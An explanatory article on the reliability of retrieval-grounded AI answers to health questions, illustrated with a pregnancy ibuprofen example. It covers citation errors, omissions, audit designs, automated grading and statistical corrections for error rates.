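# The reliability of health answers that cite retrieved sources, and whether human checking reduces their errors

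## How these systems answer health questions and what can go wrong

Many people now put health questions to AI systems that look up documents before they answer. These systems use a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. On its own, a language model answers from patterns learned in training, which go out of date, and the reader has no source document to check. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first fetches documents for the question, and the model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. This is called a retrieval-grounded answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using RAG in medicine. Guidelines and drug information change often, and health professionals want to see the evidence behind a recommendation.

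Developers also rely on the citations for safety, usually assuming that a reader who sees a source will check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Anyone measuring how often the answers are wrong, or how human checking affects the errors, must first decide what counts as an error, which is easier to see with an example question.

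### One question, step by step

Suppose a woman in week 26 of pregnancy has back pain and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Ibuprofen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). The US drug regulator, the FDA (2020), recommends that pregnant women avoid NSAIDs from week 20 onwards unless a health professional specifically advises taking them, because they can cause rare but serious kidney problems in the unborn baby, which can reduce the fluid around it. Before that recommendation, the prescribing information set the limit at week 30, when the drugs may also cause a heart problem in the baby. A good answer would therefore tell her not to take ibuprofen without first asking a doctor or pharmacist, and might add that acetaminophen (paracetamol) is an alternative to ask about.

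Someone has to build the document collection before a question arrives. In the standard design, as Kim and colleagues describe it, practitioners choose the documents, such as guidelines, journal articles and a hospital's own protocols. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses medical textbooks and small open models (a medical version of Llama 3, and Gemma 3) to answer medical licensing exam questions. A web search engine uses whatever pages it has crawled and indexed.

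Whole books are too long for the model's input, so software splits documents into passages, often called chunks. Sultana and colleagues kept each passage within a single textbook section, and when a passage reached its length limit mid-sentence, their program ended it at the previous full stop. A passage can lose necessary context even when it is cut between sentences. For example, the FDA page has a separate paragraph on low-dose aspirin that opens with the words "One exception to the above recommendations". If that paragraph is split from the ones above it, the passage no longer includes the recommendations it refers to.

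Next, an embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar lists. It does the same with the question. The usual measure of closeness between a question vector q and a passage vector p is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system ranks the passages by this value and keeps the top k. The value measures similarity in subject and wording but does not test whether a passage is correct or current. A 2019 drug label with the week-30 limit can therefore rank as high as the warning that replaced it.

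Most of the refinements are meant to improve this ranking. Some systems combine it with a keyword search. Sultana and colleagues fetched up to 150 candidate passages, then used a slower model, called a reranker, to score each passage together with the question. They kept the six best, within a limit of 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

They also had a language model rewrite the question as a search query of 8 to 12 words in textbook vocabulary, because patients and textbooks describe the same thing differently. They told the model to drop narrative detail and, where relevant, turn ages and timelines into medical categories. For the woman in week 26, that could turn the number into "second trimester", which includes weeks on both sides of the 20-week line. They kept the original question as a second query, which should reduce the problem.

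The system then gives the model the question and the passages, and the model writes an answer. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a research system for dermatology that numbers each passage. It instructs the model to answer only from the passages provided and to list the numbers of those it used. This instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will rely only on the passages. It can still write a sentence from what it learned in training and cite a passage that happens to agree.

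A model can answer from its training and then cite a document that appears to match, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their toy example, a model asked for the capital of Germany has already learned "Berlin" in training. One retrieved document contains the answer, but the model cites another, about Berlin's nightlife, because the word appears there. Other designs add citations in a separate search after the model has finished writing, so the citations cannot show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the retrieved document both supports the statement and helped produce it. Citation support means only that the document backs the claim, which readers can check by opening it. They cannot see whether the document helped produce the claim.

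An agentic system adds a loop in which a model checks the search results and can search again. In CORA, a language model from the Qwen3 family first plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. It fetches 50 candidate passages, then labels the evidence sufficient or insufficient and states what is missing. For the ibuprofen question, a first search might return general pages about painkillers in pregnancy and the verdict "insufficient: nothing on weeks 20 to 30". The model then rewrites the query to look for the missing information and searches again, stopping when the verdict is "sufficient" or after three rounds in all. The system pools the results, removes duplicates, reranks them and passes the ten best to the model that writes the answer. The search can therefore end with the evidence still labelled insufficient, and the verdict can also be wrong because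 a model produces it.

### Where people meet these systems

Web search is probably the most familiar setting. Google describes AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and AI Mode, its conversational search, as retrieval-augmented generation over its ordinary search index. The model can also issue several related searches at once, which Google calls query fan-out. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) relays further detail from Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. For an AI Overview, the model receives snippets of the top-ranked pages, writes the response from the search results, and then cites and links pages that support it. Page layout and variety among the sources also affect which links are displayed, so the most prominent link is not necessarily the strongest evidence.

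Google also describes safeguards for sensitive topics. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's New Documentation Shows How AI Search Ranks Web Pages*, Google says the systems should not show an AI answer where one could pose a safety risk or where reliable consensus is lacking, and that they check responses against a range of sources. Google is describing how the systems are designed to work, and it gives no error rates.

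General chatbots do much the same once a developer connects them to a search engine. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, for instance, explains how to connect the company's Gemini models to public web data. A chatbot may also answer without searching, and links in the answer are often the only sign that it searched.

Reference tools for clinicians tend to use a narrower collection of sources. CORA's collection consists of 72 European dermatology guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 case reports. Chanda and colleagues chose an openly available model, Llama 4 Scout, for the part of their study that involved physicians because, they argue, a clinic with identifiable patient data needs to run the model on its own machines and keep the version fixed. Kim and colleagues list other medical uses of retrieval, including triage, diagnosis and screening patients for trials.

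### The kinds of error

An answer about ibuprofen may contain a dozen statements, some right and some wrong, so it helps to judge them one at a time. A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself. A factual error is a claim that conflicts with the best medical evidence, such as "Ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy," whether or not it has a citation.

A claim can also be true while its citation fails to support it. For example, an answer may give the 20-week limit correctly but link to a page about ibuprofen doses for children. Anyone who opens that page will notice the mismatch, but many failures involve a single detail and are harder to spot. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on automatic citation checking, gives an example in which the claim mentions 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source reports 500 volunteers from 8. Chanda and colleagues note that a source can cover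 the right disease and the right drug but still lack the evidence needed to establish the answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) also describes cases where a model confuses the relationships between people and events across several complex texts.

Answers also make false claims that their cited sources do support. Suppose the answer tells the woman that the warning against ibuprofen starts at week 30 and cites prescribing information from 2019. The advice would be out of date even though the citation is accurate. Sources on the open web may also be unreliable. According to 9to5Google, Google said it had limited satire and humour in AI Overviews and restricted user-generated content in responses that could mislead.

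Some answers also cite documents that do not exist, such as a journal article on "ibuprofen safety in the third trimester" with a plausible title, author and year. Wallat and colleagues associate these references mainly with models that have no retrieval component, such as early versions of ChatGPT, and consider them relatively easy to spot. Readers have to check to spot them, however, and *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023) raised the concern that invented references look credible enough that users won't. A system that cites by passage number is less able to invent references, because software can check each number against the list of retrieved passages. The risk remains when the model writes out titles and web addresses itself.

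An answer can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. For example, an answer might explain, with a good citation, that NSAIDs can cause a heart problem in the unborn baby from around week 30 of pregnancy, but leave out the kidney risk from week 20. A woman in week 26 could then conclude that she can safely take them for another month. Checking for omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. Kim and colleagues used model answers divided into "must-have" and "nice-to-have" statements, and counted how many of the must-have statements each response covered.

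The last kind of error depends on who is asking. "Avoid all NSAIDs, including aspirin, after week 20" is sound advice for most pregnant women, but the FDA makes an exception for low-dose aspirin (81 mg), which doctors recommend for certain pregnancy-related conditions. If the woman asking is taking it on her doctor's advice, this answer could lead her to stop a treatment she needs. A rater who sees the answer without the patient's details cannot catch this error.

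### Truth and support

Support needs to be defined separately from truth, and *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides such a definition. A cited text P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The reader first fills in whatever the statement leaves to context, so "avoid it after that point" becomes "pregnant women should avoid ibuprofen after week 20". The test deliberately ignores the quality of P, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to a separate measurement.

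Truth and support can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | The cited source supports the claim | The cited source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | "Avoid ibuprofen from week 20", with a link to the FDA warning of 2020 | "Avoid ibuprofen from week 20", with a link to a page on doses for children |
| **The claim is false** | "The warning against ibuprofen starts at week 30", with a link to a label from 2019 | "The warning against ibuprofen starts at week 30", with a link to the FDA warning of 2020 |

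A false claim that its source supports is the hardest kind of error for a reader to notice. Opening the source exposes a false claim that the source does not back, but a reader who opens the old label will find the week-30 limit printed in an official document and end up more confident in the wrong answer than someone who never checked. A program that compares claims with sources will also pass the claim. Readers could still catch the error through prior knowledge or a second source, but most people who ask such a question lack that knowledge, and they have little reason to look further once the first source has confirmed the answer. The date on the label helps only readers who know that the advice has changed.

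Wallat and colleagues explicitly allow that a wrong answer can correctly cite a document that contains false information. Chanda and colleagues, however, write that no cited source could truly have supported CORA's incorrect answers. That would be true if everything in a collection were correct and current, and a collection of guidelines and textbooks comes closer to that than the open web does. But CORA's case reports go back to 2004, and *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* names clinical medicine among the fields where citations may quickly go out of date. Under the "According to P" test, an old document still supports the claim it makes, even if that claim is now out of date.

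### Precision, recall and agreement

Nearly all work on these systems uses two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items a system returns that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct items that it returns. Suppose the collection holds ten passages that would help with the ibuprofen question, and the system returns six passages, of which four help. Precision is 4/6, or 67%, and recall is 4/10, or 40%. In practice nobody has read the whole collection, so the total number of helpful passages is unknown. Kim and colleagues measured what they call coverage, the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top passages supports.

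For citations, precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and recall is the share of claims with an accurate citation. Precision can be much higher than recall. An answer with five good citations for the fact that ibuprofen is a painkiller, but none for the one-week limit on taking it, has perfect citation precision and is of little use. The same measures apply to an automatic grader, a language model or program that judges claims in place of a human expert. Its precision is the share of the claims it flags as wrong that are wrong, and its recall is the share of all wrong claims that it flags.

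All of these figures rest on somebody's judgement, so researchers often have two people rate the same items and report how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters the raters when one verdict is much more common than the other. Imagine two physicians who each mark 90 of 100 claims as true and who disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but with so many "true" verdicts they would agree about 82% of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that Kim and colleagues report, corrects for this:

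alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Here the agreement score is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low score can mean careless rating, vague instructions or a question on which competent clinicians differ. A high score does not mean the raters are right. For example, two physicians who learned the week-30 limit and missed the change would agree on the wrong answer for the woman in week 26.

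## Measuring how often the answers are wrong

An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers graded. To measure it, researchers choose the questions, decide what counts as correct, have experts grade the answers, and decide whether a program can do some of the grading. Each of these choices can change the result, so two careful teams can report very different rates for the same system.

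### Choosing the questions

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five publicly available chatbots 50 health questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. *BMJ Open* published their audit in 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

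The figure is high partly because the researchers chose five subjects prone to misinformation (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists some of the questions, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?" This adversarial testing is a good way to find weaknesses, but most people aren't trying to make a chatbot fail, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

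The form of the question also mattered. A closed question, like the one about 5G, often has a single correct answer, while an open question usually asks for a list, which gives the chatbot more chances to go wrong. Asking which supplements are "best" also assumes that some are worth taking. Open questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Half the questions were open and half were closed, so 32% of the answers to open questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% of the answers to closed ones. The same five chatbots answered both kinds under the same grading rules, so the gap comes from the questions.

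Researchers at Penn State reported nearly 76% accuracy for everyday questions from general users. Roughly one answer in four was inaccurate, about half the rate in the *BMJ Open* audit. The two teams used different standards of correctness as well as different questions, so the questions may explain only part of the difference.

The audit is probably weak evidence about retrieval-grounded answers. BMJ Group does not report whether web search was on, but it quotes the researchers as saying that chatbots by default "do not access real-time data", which suggests the researchers believed the answers came from training. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the researchers also asked the chatbots for scientific references. Some of the references were invented, which is more typical of models without retrieval. The models were also old. Hedrih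 gives the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

Press investigations test current search products, but they collect bad answers without counting the good ones, so they can't show how often errors occur. In January 2026, Google removed its AI Overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver tests after the Guardian found misleading health summaries, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*. Such investigations establish that an error happened and sometimes get it fixed.

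To estimate how often users get wrong answers, researchers would ideally draw questions at random from logs of what people ask. Outsiders rarely have those logs, so they look for substitutes. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew 168 candidate questions about mpox, a viral infection, from search trends, public forums, patient leaflets and guidelines. Merging duplicates and screening the rest for relevance and balance left 52 questions across 12 topics. Such a set covers the subject well, but a rare question about a dangerous situation counts as much as one that thousands of people ask every day.

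*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent of these audits of search products. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, the team sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions. The questions are long for search queries, with a median of 31 words, but the main conclusions held when the team repeated the analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer.

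Studies should also record the date and settings of their tests, because the systems keep changing. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* reports a test by the company Oumi of 4,326 AI Overviews, which were not specifically about health. Oumi rated 85% of them accurate when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them and 91% after the switch to Gemini 3. Zheng and colleagues recorded the model name that each chatbot displayed, the type of account, the search setting and the city they searched from, and they opened a new session for every question. They asked each question only once, so their results do not show how often a chatbot would answer differently a second time.

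### Fixing the standard and grading the answers

Researchers should write down what a correct answer contains before they see any of the answers. Otherwise graders can mistakenly assume that a fluent response covers what matters. For each of the 52 mpox questions, an infectious-disease physician and a specialist nurse wrote a suggested answer and noted the guideline it was based on. Neither took part in the grading. Two outside experts later reviewed all 52 entries and accepted them unchanged.

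A prepared answer also makes it possible to count omissions. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers first answered patients' questions from a university hospital's fact sheets and divided those answers into statements. They then divided each chatbot answer the same way and matched the two lists. A fact-sheet statement with no match in the chatbot's answer is an omission.

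HealthBench also assigns each criterion a point value from −10 to +10. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues could score 3,474 AI Overviews, using 41,180 criteria in total, about 30% of which described something the answer should avoid.

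In their results, the error rate depended heavily on the standard used. One HealthBench criterion is that an answer contains no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the 861 overviews with that criterion met it. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to watch for, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one. Among the overviews that had passed the general check, 28% still made a named claim. One named claim was advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Such advice sounds cautious, so a grader asked only whether anything is incorrect could easily let it pass.

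The same overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Of the lost accuracy points, 89% were for missing content and only 11% were for errors in what the overviews stated. Agnoli and colleagues note that the physicians wrote their criteria for responses slightly longer than an AI Overview, which may have lowered the scores. A short answer can leave out details without misleading anyone, but omissions matter more when they concern safety. Agnoli and colleagues describe an audit of baby care and pregnancy searches in which the vast majority of overviews lacked basic medical safeguards.

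Zheng and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether an answer was safe. In May 2026 they tested ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.0, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Doubao and Qwen3.5, all with search switched on. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least three of five trained raters judged it so. By this rule, the share of safe answers ranged from 86.5% to 92.3% across the chatbots. The rule prevents one unusually strict rater from deciding the result, but it also counts an answer as safe when two clinicians considered it unsafe. The team published the individual ratings, so readers can apply a stricter rule.

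The raters worked independently and saw the chatbots only as Model 1 to Model 6, although the style of an answer could still reveal which chatbot wrote it. Independent grading matters because qualified people disagree. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the experts reached only moderate agreement on factuality, with an alpha of 0.51. When graders disagree that often, researchers need a rule for settling disputes, and they should report how much the error rate would change under a different rule.

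### How many answers to grade

Suppose experts grade 200 randomly chosen answers and find ten wrong. The observed rate is 5%, but another 200 answers from the same system might contain six errors, or fifteen. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. Wilson's method works well when errors are rare. For an observed share p among n answers, the two limits are

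[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 10 of 200 answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 2.7% to 9.0%, so the system could be wrong as rarely as once in 37 answers or as often as once in 11. Halving the width of that interval takes roughly four times as many answers.

Finding no errors in a sample also doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that 300 answers contain no errors is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 answers is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%. Statisticians estimate the highest plausible rate after a perfect score by dividing 3 by the number of answers. For a product that answers a million health questions a day, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong answers daily.

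Many audits are much smaller than this. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports on 11 answers about a wrist injury from each of four chatbots. Four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, while none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. These samples are too small to rank the chatbots clearly, because the interval for four errors in 11 answers is 15% to 65%, which overlaps the interval of zero to 26% for no errors in 11.

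The mpox results have the same limitation. The safest chatbot gave four unsafe answers out of 52 and the least safe gave seven, with intervals of about 3% to 18% and 7% to 25%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between any two chatbots, but all six gave some unsafe answers.

Grading individual claims instead of whole answers enlarges the sample, but claims from the same answer tend to fail together, so the formula gives an interval that is too narrow. For example, two hundred answers with ten claims each give 2,000 claims, and if 5% are wrong, the formula gives an interval of 4.1% to 6.0%. If a system retrieves the outdated ibuprofen label for the woman in week 26, that one document may cause it to give the wrong starting week for the limit, give the wrong reason for it, and tell her she has a month left before it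 applies.

Researchers can allow for this by dividing the number of claims by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of claims per answer and ρ measures how alike the claims in one answer are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). With ten claims per answer and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 2,000 claims then carry about as much information as 714 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 3.6% to 6.9%. Answers can be related too. The 250 answers in the *BMJ Open* audit came from only 50 questions, and if one chatbot gets a question wrong, the others may well get it wrong too.

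The error rate per claim is also much lower than the error rate per answer. If 2% of claims were wrong, independently of one another, an answer with 12 claims would contain at least one error about 22% of the time. If errors cluster in the same answers, that figure is lower but still above 2%. Anyone comparing two published rates first needs to check whether each team counted claims or answers.

### Handing the grading to a program

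Agnoli and colleagues could not have had physicians check 41,180 criteria by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an automatic grader. On 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded, they compared verdicts with the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When the scores for "met" and "not met" are averaged, GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.707, slightly above the 0.681 that the physicians reached with one another. This is reassuring, although the physicians had already done much of the difficult work by writing out what a good answer to each question needed to contain, and GPT-4.1 only had to look for it.

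Most answers come without such a list, so the grader has to find the evidence itself. The usual procedure comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A program splits a text into small claims, looks up each one in a reference source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. MedScore, from 2025, adapts the procedure to medical answers.

MedScore first uses a language model to split an answer into claims, and is designed to keep the conditions with each claim. For example, the answer "Ibuprofen is an NSAID. If you are past week 20, avoid it unless your doctor advises otherwise, because it can harm the baby's kidneys" should produce a claim like "Women who are more than 20 weeks pregnant should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it." Without the conditions, the claim would be "avoid ibuprofen", which is false as general advice. MedScore then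 uses each claim to search a medical collection, and another language model judges the claim against the retrieved passages.

The grader is therefore also a retrieval system, and an outdated document can cause errors in its grades just as it can in the answers it grades.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, measured how well this procedure finds the errors that clinicians find. They used MedExpert, a set of 540 medical questions with model-written answers. Clinicians specialising in mental health or prenatal care had highlighted false parts of the answers and written down their reasons. Huang and colleagues used MedScore to split the answers into claims, then retrieved ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million. The collection came from PubMed abstracts and articles, the clinical reference StatPearls and medical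 textbooks.

The study compared four retrievers. MedCPT is an embedding model trained on medical searches, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a general-purpose one. RRF-2 merges the rankings of MedCPT and a keyword search, and RRF-4 also includes the rankings of two more embedding models. Six language models graded the results: GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B, Mistral Small 3, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 with medical training.

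Each grader could label a claim as supported, refuted, without evidence, or, where the passages conflicted, ambiguous. The number of errors a grader is credited with finding depends on which of these labels count as flagging an error. The table gives recall for GPT-5.4 with the Qwen3 retriever on three datasets: MedExpert, a smaller part of MedExpert whose labels five more clinicians had double-checked, and SciFact, a set of expert-written claims from research articles.

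| Verdicts that count as flagging an error | MedExpert | Double-checked part of MedExpert | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted only | 17.0% | 25.6% | 81.4% |
| Refuted or without evidence | 33.9% | 41.9% | 86.9% |
| Refuted, without evidence or ambiguous | 45.1% | 55.8% | 97.0% |

Even on the most generous count, the grader missed more than half of the errors that clinicians had marked in MedExpert. Flagging more claims also produced more false alarms. The F1 scores that Huang and colleagues report imply that precision, the share of flagged claims that clinicians had also marked, was about 6% when only "refuted" counts as a flag and about 3% when all three verdicts do.

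Huang and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between MedExpert and SciFact. First, the collection may not contain the evidence. For SciFact and a related dataset, it contained between 81% and 90% of the passages that settle the claims, whereas a chatbot can make a claim that no document addresses. Second, evidence in the collection can be hard to find among 30 million passages. Third, a passage on the right subject may not match the claim closely enough to decide it. For example, a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours might have to be checked against a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. To compare them, the grader has to assume a weight and multiply.

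More powerful components helped little. When only "refuted" counted as a flag, recall on the double-checked part of MedExpert ranged from 18.6% to 25.6% across the four retrievers. Replacing the fixed collection with Google searches lowered recall to between 15% and 17%. GPT-5.4 had the same recall at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, despite using eight times as many tokens. Medical training doubled Gemma's recall, but only from 8.1% to 16.3%.

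Mistral Small 3, the smallest of the six graders, had the highest recall, 34.9%, but this isn't a good reason to choose it. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 check the graders' written reasoning, and it judged 64% of Mistral Small 3's reasoning correct at every step, against 89% for GPT-5.4. They concluded that Mistral's lead was mostly luck. The sample is also small. All the published percentages fit a total of 86 marked errors, which would mean Mistral flagged 30 and GPT-5.4 flagged 22.

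GPT-5.4 reasoned well but still missed three-quarters of the errors, most likely because the evidence it was working from was poor. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best retriever met all five of the study's quality requirements, which included addressing the right patient group and directly confirming or contradicting the claim. For MedCPT, the medical retriever, 2% did.

These figures are only as accurate as the clinicians' labels, which may be incomplete. A clinician reading a long answer can overlook an error, and if the grader flags it, that flag counts as a false alarm. Measured precision could then be much too low, because some of the 97 apparent false alarms could be real errors. Recall is affected less directly, since it counts only the errors that clinicians marked, but it can also be too low. Suppose some answers contain 100 errors, of which clinicians marked 60. If the grader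 flagged 27 of those 60, its measured recall would be 45%. If it also flagged all 40 that the clinicians missed, its true recall would be 67%.

Clinicians may also have marked some correct claims as false, which would make the grader's recall look worse than it is. Recall was higher on the double-checked labels, between 26% and 56%, so faulty labels may explain some of the shortfall. But even at 56% recall, the grader missed 44% of the errors. A more complete test would mix the claims that only the grader flagged with others and give them to new clinicians who don't know which are which. Until someone does that, the low recall is much better established than the low precision.

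### What model graders miss

The procedure also misses omissions, because a program that splits an answer into claims can only check the claims the answer contains. If an answer leaves out the kidney risk from week 20, no claim about it reaches the search step. One could ask a language model whether anything important is missing, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works.

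One study examined AI scribes, which write a clinical note from a recorded consultation rather than answer questions. It used 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was accurate, and the other differed by a single error, either a fact removed or something added or changed. A grader succeeded if it scored the flawed note lower, so guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight grader designs, the success rate was 79% to 94% for additions and changes but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

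Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs didn't produce a usable detector. The grader did better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. A system built this way detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Putting the same procedure into a single long instruction increased detection to 36.9% and false alarms to 6.2%.

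A grader checking a scribe's notes can take its list of facts from the transcript. A health question from the public has no transcript, so someone with medical knowledge has to supply the list, as the physicians did for HealthBench. The low completeness score for AI Overviews comes from checking each criterion separately in this way, and is more trustworthy than a model's overall rating of completeness.

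### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An imperfect grader can still give a usable error rate if researchers know how often it is wrong. They need its sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of correct claims that it passes. The grader flags some claims rightly and others wrongly, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

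Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The same share of flagged claims can correspond to different true error rates, depending on the grader's sensitivity. Suppose a grader flags 20% of claims as wrong and has a specificity of 0.95. If its sensitivity is 0.90, the true error rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 18%. If its sensitivity is 0.45, close to the best result for GPT-5.4 on the full MedExpert set, the true rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.45 − 0.05), or 37.5%.

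In a batch of 1,000 claims, an error rate of 37.5% means 375 errors. The grader flags 200 claims, of which about 169 are errors and 31 are correct. A team that had experts review only the flagged claims would find the grader right about 84% of the time and might well decide to trust it. But the other 206 errors are among the 800 claims it passed, roughly one in four of which is wrong. To estimate the grader's sensitivity, experts therefore also have to grade a random sample of the passed claims.

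Specificity matters just as much. With a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.85 instead of 0.95, the same 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 17%. The 0.95 is an assumption, and a grader that counts every "ambiguous" claim as an error would probably have a lower specificity. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in either one greatly change the estimated true rate.

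Agnoli and colleagues applied this kind of correction to HallOumi, a program that classifies whether a cited page supports a statement. The formula here estimates the share of supported statements, but the arithmetic is the same. Human coders checked 100 statements and considered 67 supported. HallOumi classified 51 of those 67 as supported, a sensitivity of 0.76, and 30 of the 33 that the coders considered unsupported as unsupported, a specificity of 0.91. Correcting for these rates raised the estimated share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%.

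The 95% interval around that estimate runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, even though HallOumi judged 12,175 statements. With a perfect grader, a sample of that size would give a margin of about one percentage point, ignoring any correlation between statements from the same overview. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 statements that people checked by hand, so checking several hundred more by hand would narrow the interval far more than running HallOumi on another 12,000. The hand-checked sample also has to resemble the claims the grader will judge. A team that measured a grader's sensitivity on SciFact and used it to correct results on answers like those in MedExpert would underestimate how many errors the grader had missed.

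## Checking whether the citations support the claims

A citation can fail in several ways. The reference may not exist, or the link may not open. The document may be about something else, or be on the subject but not support the claim. It may also support the claim but be unreliable or out of date. These failures get harder to check for in that order. A program can test a link in a second, while judging whether a guideline is still current takes someone who knows the field. An auditor can stop at any point and still call the citations "accurate", so readers need to know which checks the auditor ran. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, makes a similar distinction and notes that a displayed citation often establishes only that the source exists, and sometimes doesn't establish even that.

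### Existence, links and subject

To check that a reference exists, someone looks up its title, authors and journal in a database such as PubMed. Lotan, Omar and colleagues did this for OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based reference tool for clinicians, in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (2026). They gave it 150 standardised prompts and analysed all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated, although three abstracts had attribution errors. By the statistical rule of three, which divides 3 by the number checked when no cases are found, the highest plausible rate of fabrication is about 0.06%, or somewhat higher if fabrications tend to occur in the same answers.

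That is a good result, and a great improvement on the invented references of early chatbots. But Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references support OpenEvidence's claims, so a tool could get the same score even if none of its 4,979 genuine articles supported the sentence citing it.

A program checks a link by requesting the page and recording whether any text comes back. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) found that 99% of the links from GPT-4 with web search worked, compared with 41% to 69% for four models without search. The researchers also looked up a sample of the dead links in an internet archive. For every model, the archive held earlier copies of at most 6.5% of them, so most of the dead links had probably never led to a page.

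A link that opens may still lead to the wrong document. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, has a separate category for links that lead to a different source from the one named but one that still contains the information.

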